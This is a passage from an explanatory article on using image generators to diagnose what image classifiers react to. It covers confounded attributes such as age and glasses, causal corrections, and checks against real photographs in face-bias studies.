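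A cluster shows where a model fails but doesn't isolate the cause. PaliGemma wrongly detected leopards in pictures of beads, and Augustin and colleagues suggest that "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, may be responsible. The beads in the cluster were a different kind, so their explanation remains a guess.

### When two attributes move together

A generator that changes two attributes at once can lead a diagnosis to blame the wrong one. Suppose an age classifier relies entirely on glasses. Its score rises by $b_g = 1$ when a face gains glasses and does not respond to other signs of age, so $b_a = 0$. An edit labelled "older" raises apparent age by 1, but it also adds glasses to 40% of faces. The average change in the score is

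$$1 \times b_a + 0.4 \times b_g = 0.4,$$

and the diagnosis reports that the classifier reacts to wrinkles or grey hair. StyleGAN's W space has exactly this problem with age and glasses.

Measuring what each edit actually changes can correct the error. A second edit that adds glasses to every face without changing age raises the score by 1, so $b_g = 1$. Subtracting $0.4 \times 1$ from the first result leaves $b_a = 0$. The correction assumes that the effects are additive and that someone has measured every attribute that matters. It fails if every available edit changes age and glasses in the same proportion, because the two equations are then multiples of each other.

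The tests of StylEx and ZOOM don't rule out such mixtures of attributes. Lang and colleagues asked people for the most prominent change, so fainter ones could go unmentioned. Luo and colleagues used CLIP to confirm that each edit mostly changed the intended attribute, but CLIP had also supplied the edit directions. If CLIP confuses two attributes, the check may miss the mistake. Luo and colleagues also repeated the diagnosis of the classifier biased towards bangs with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes. The result for bangs was the same, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to everything else, probably, they say, because AttGAN separates attributes better. Some of the sensitivity ZOOM found to other attributes may therefore come from bangs that changed along with them.

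In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use StyleGAN2 to make grids of faces that vary in attributes such as skin tone and hair length. They have people label the faces, then adjust their estimates for any other attributes that changed. They generally avoid labelling with a classifier, because its errors in separating correlated attributes would affect the diagnosis.

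Some attributes should change together, such as age and grey hair. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, warn that a latent space contains no model of causation. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, add a causal model of how the attributes influence each other. They found that a classifier of attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces, a result that depends on the causal model being correct.

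### Checking the diagnosis on real photographs

If the suspected cause is an object, the most direct check is to paste a photo of it into other photographs, as Casper and colleagues did with the traffic light. The rest of each photograph stays the same, whereas a generator might change something else too. Pasting doesn't work when the suspected cause is age, pose or lighting.

A researcher can collect photographs of every combination of the attributes. For age and glasses, this means young and old people, each with and without glasses. If the classifier calls young people old much more often when they wear glasses, and age makes little difference among people without glasses, then glasses are more likely than age to be the cause.

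A set of photographs that lacks some combinations of attributes can be as misleading as a generator. An earlier study tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament and found the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so hair length might explain part of the difference. When they repeated the comparison with their own classifiers, photographs indicated biases related to gender and skin colour, while generated faces indicated biases related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. This disagreement doesn't show which diagnosis is right, because the generator might also have changed something that nobody labelled. Photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned women with both short and long hair would directly test how much skin colour and hair length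 each contribute to the errors.
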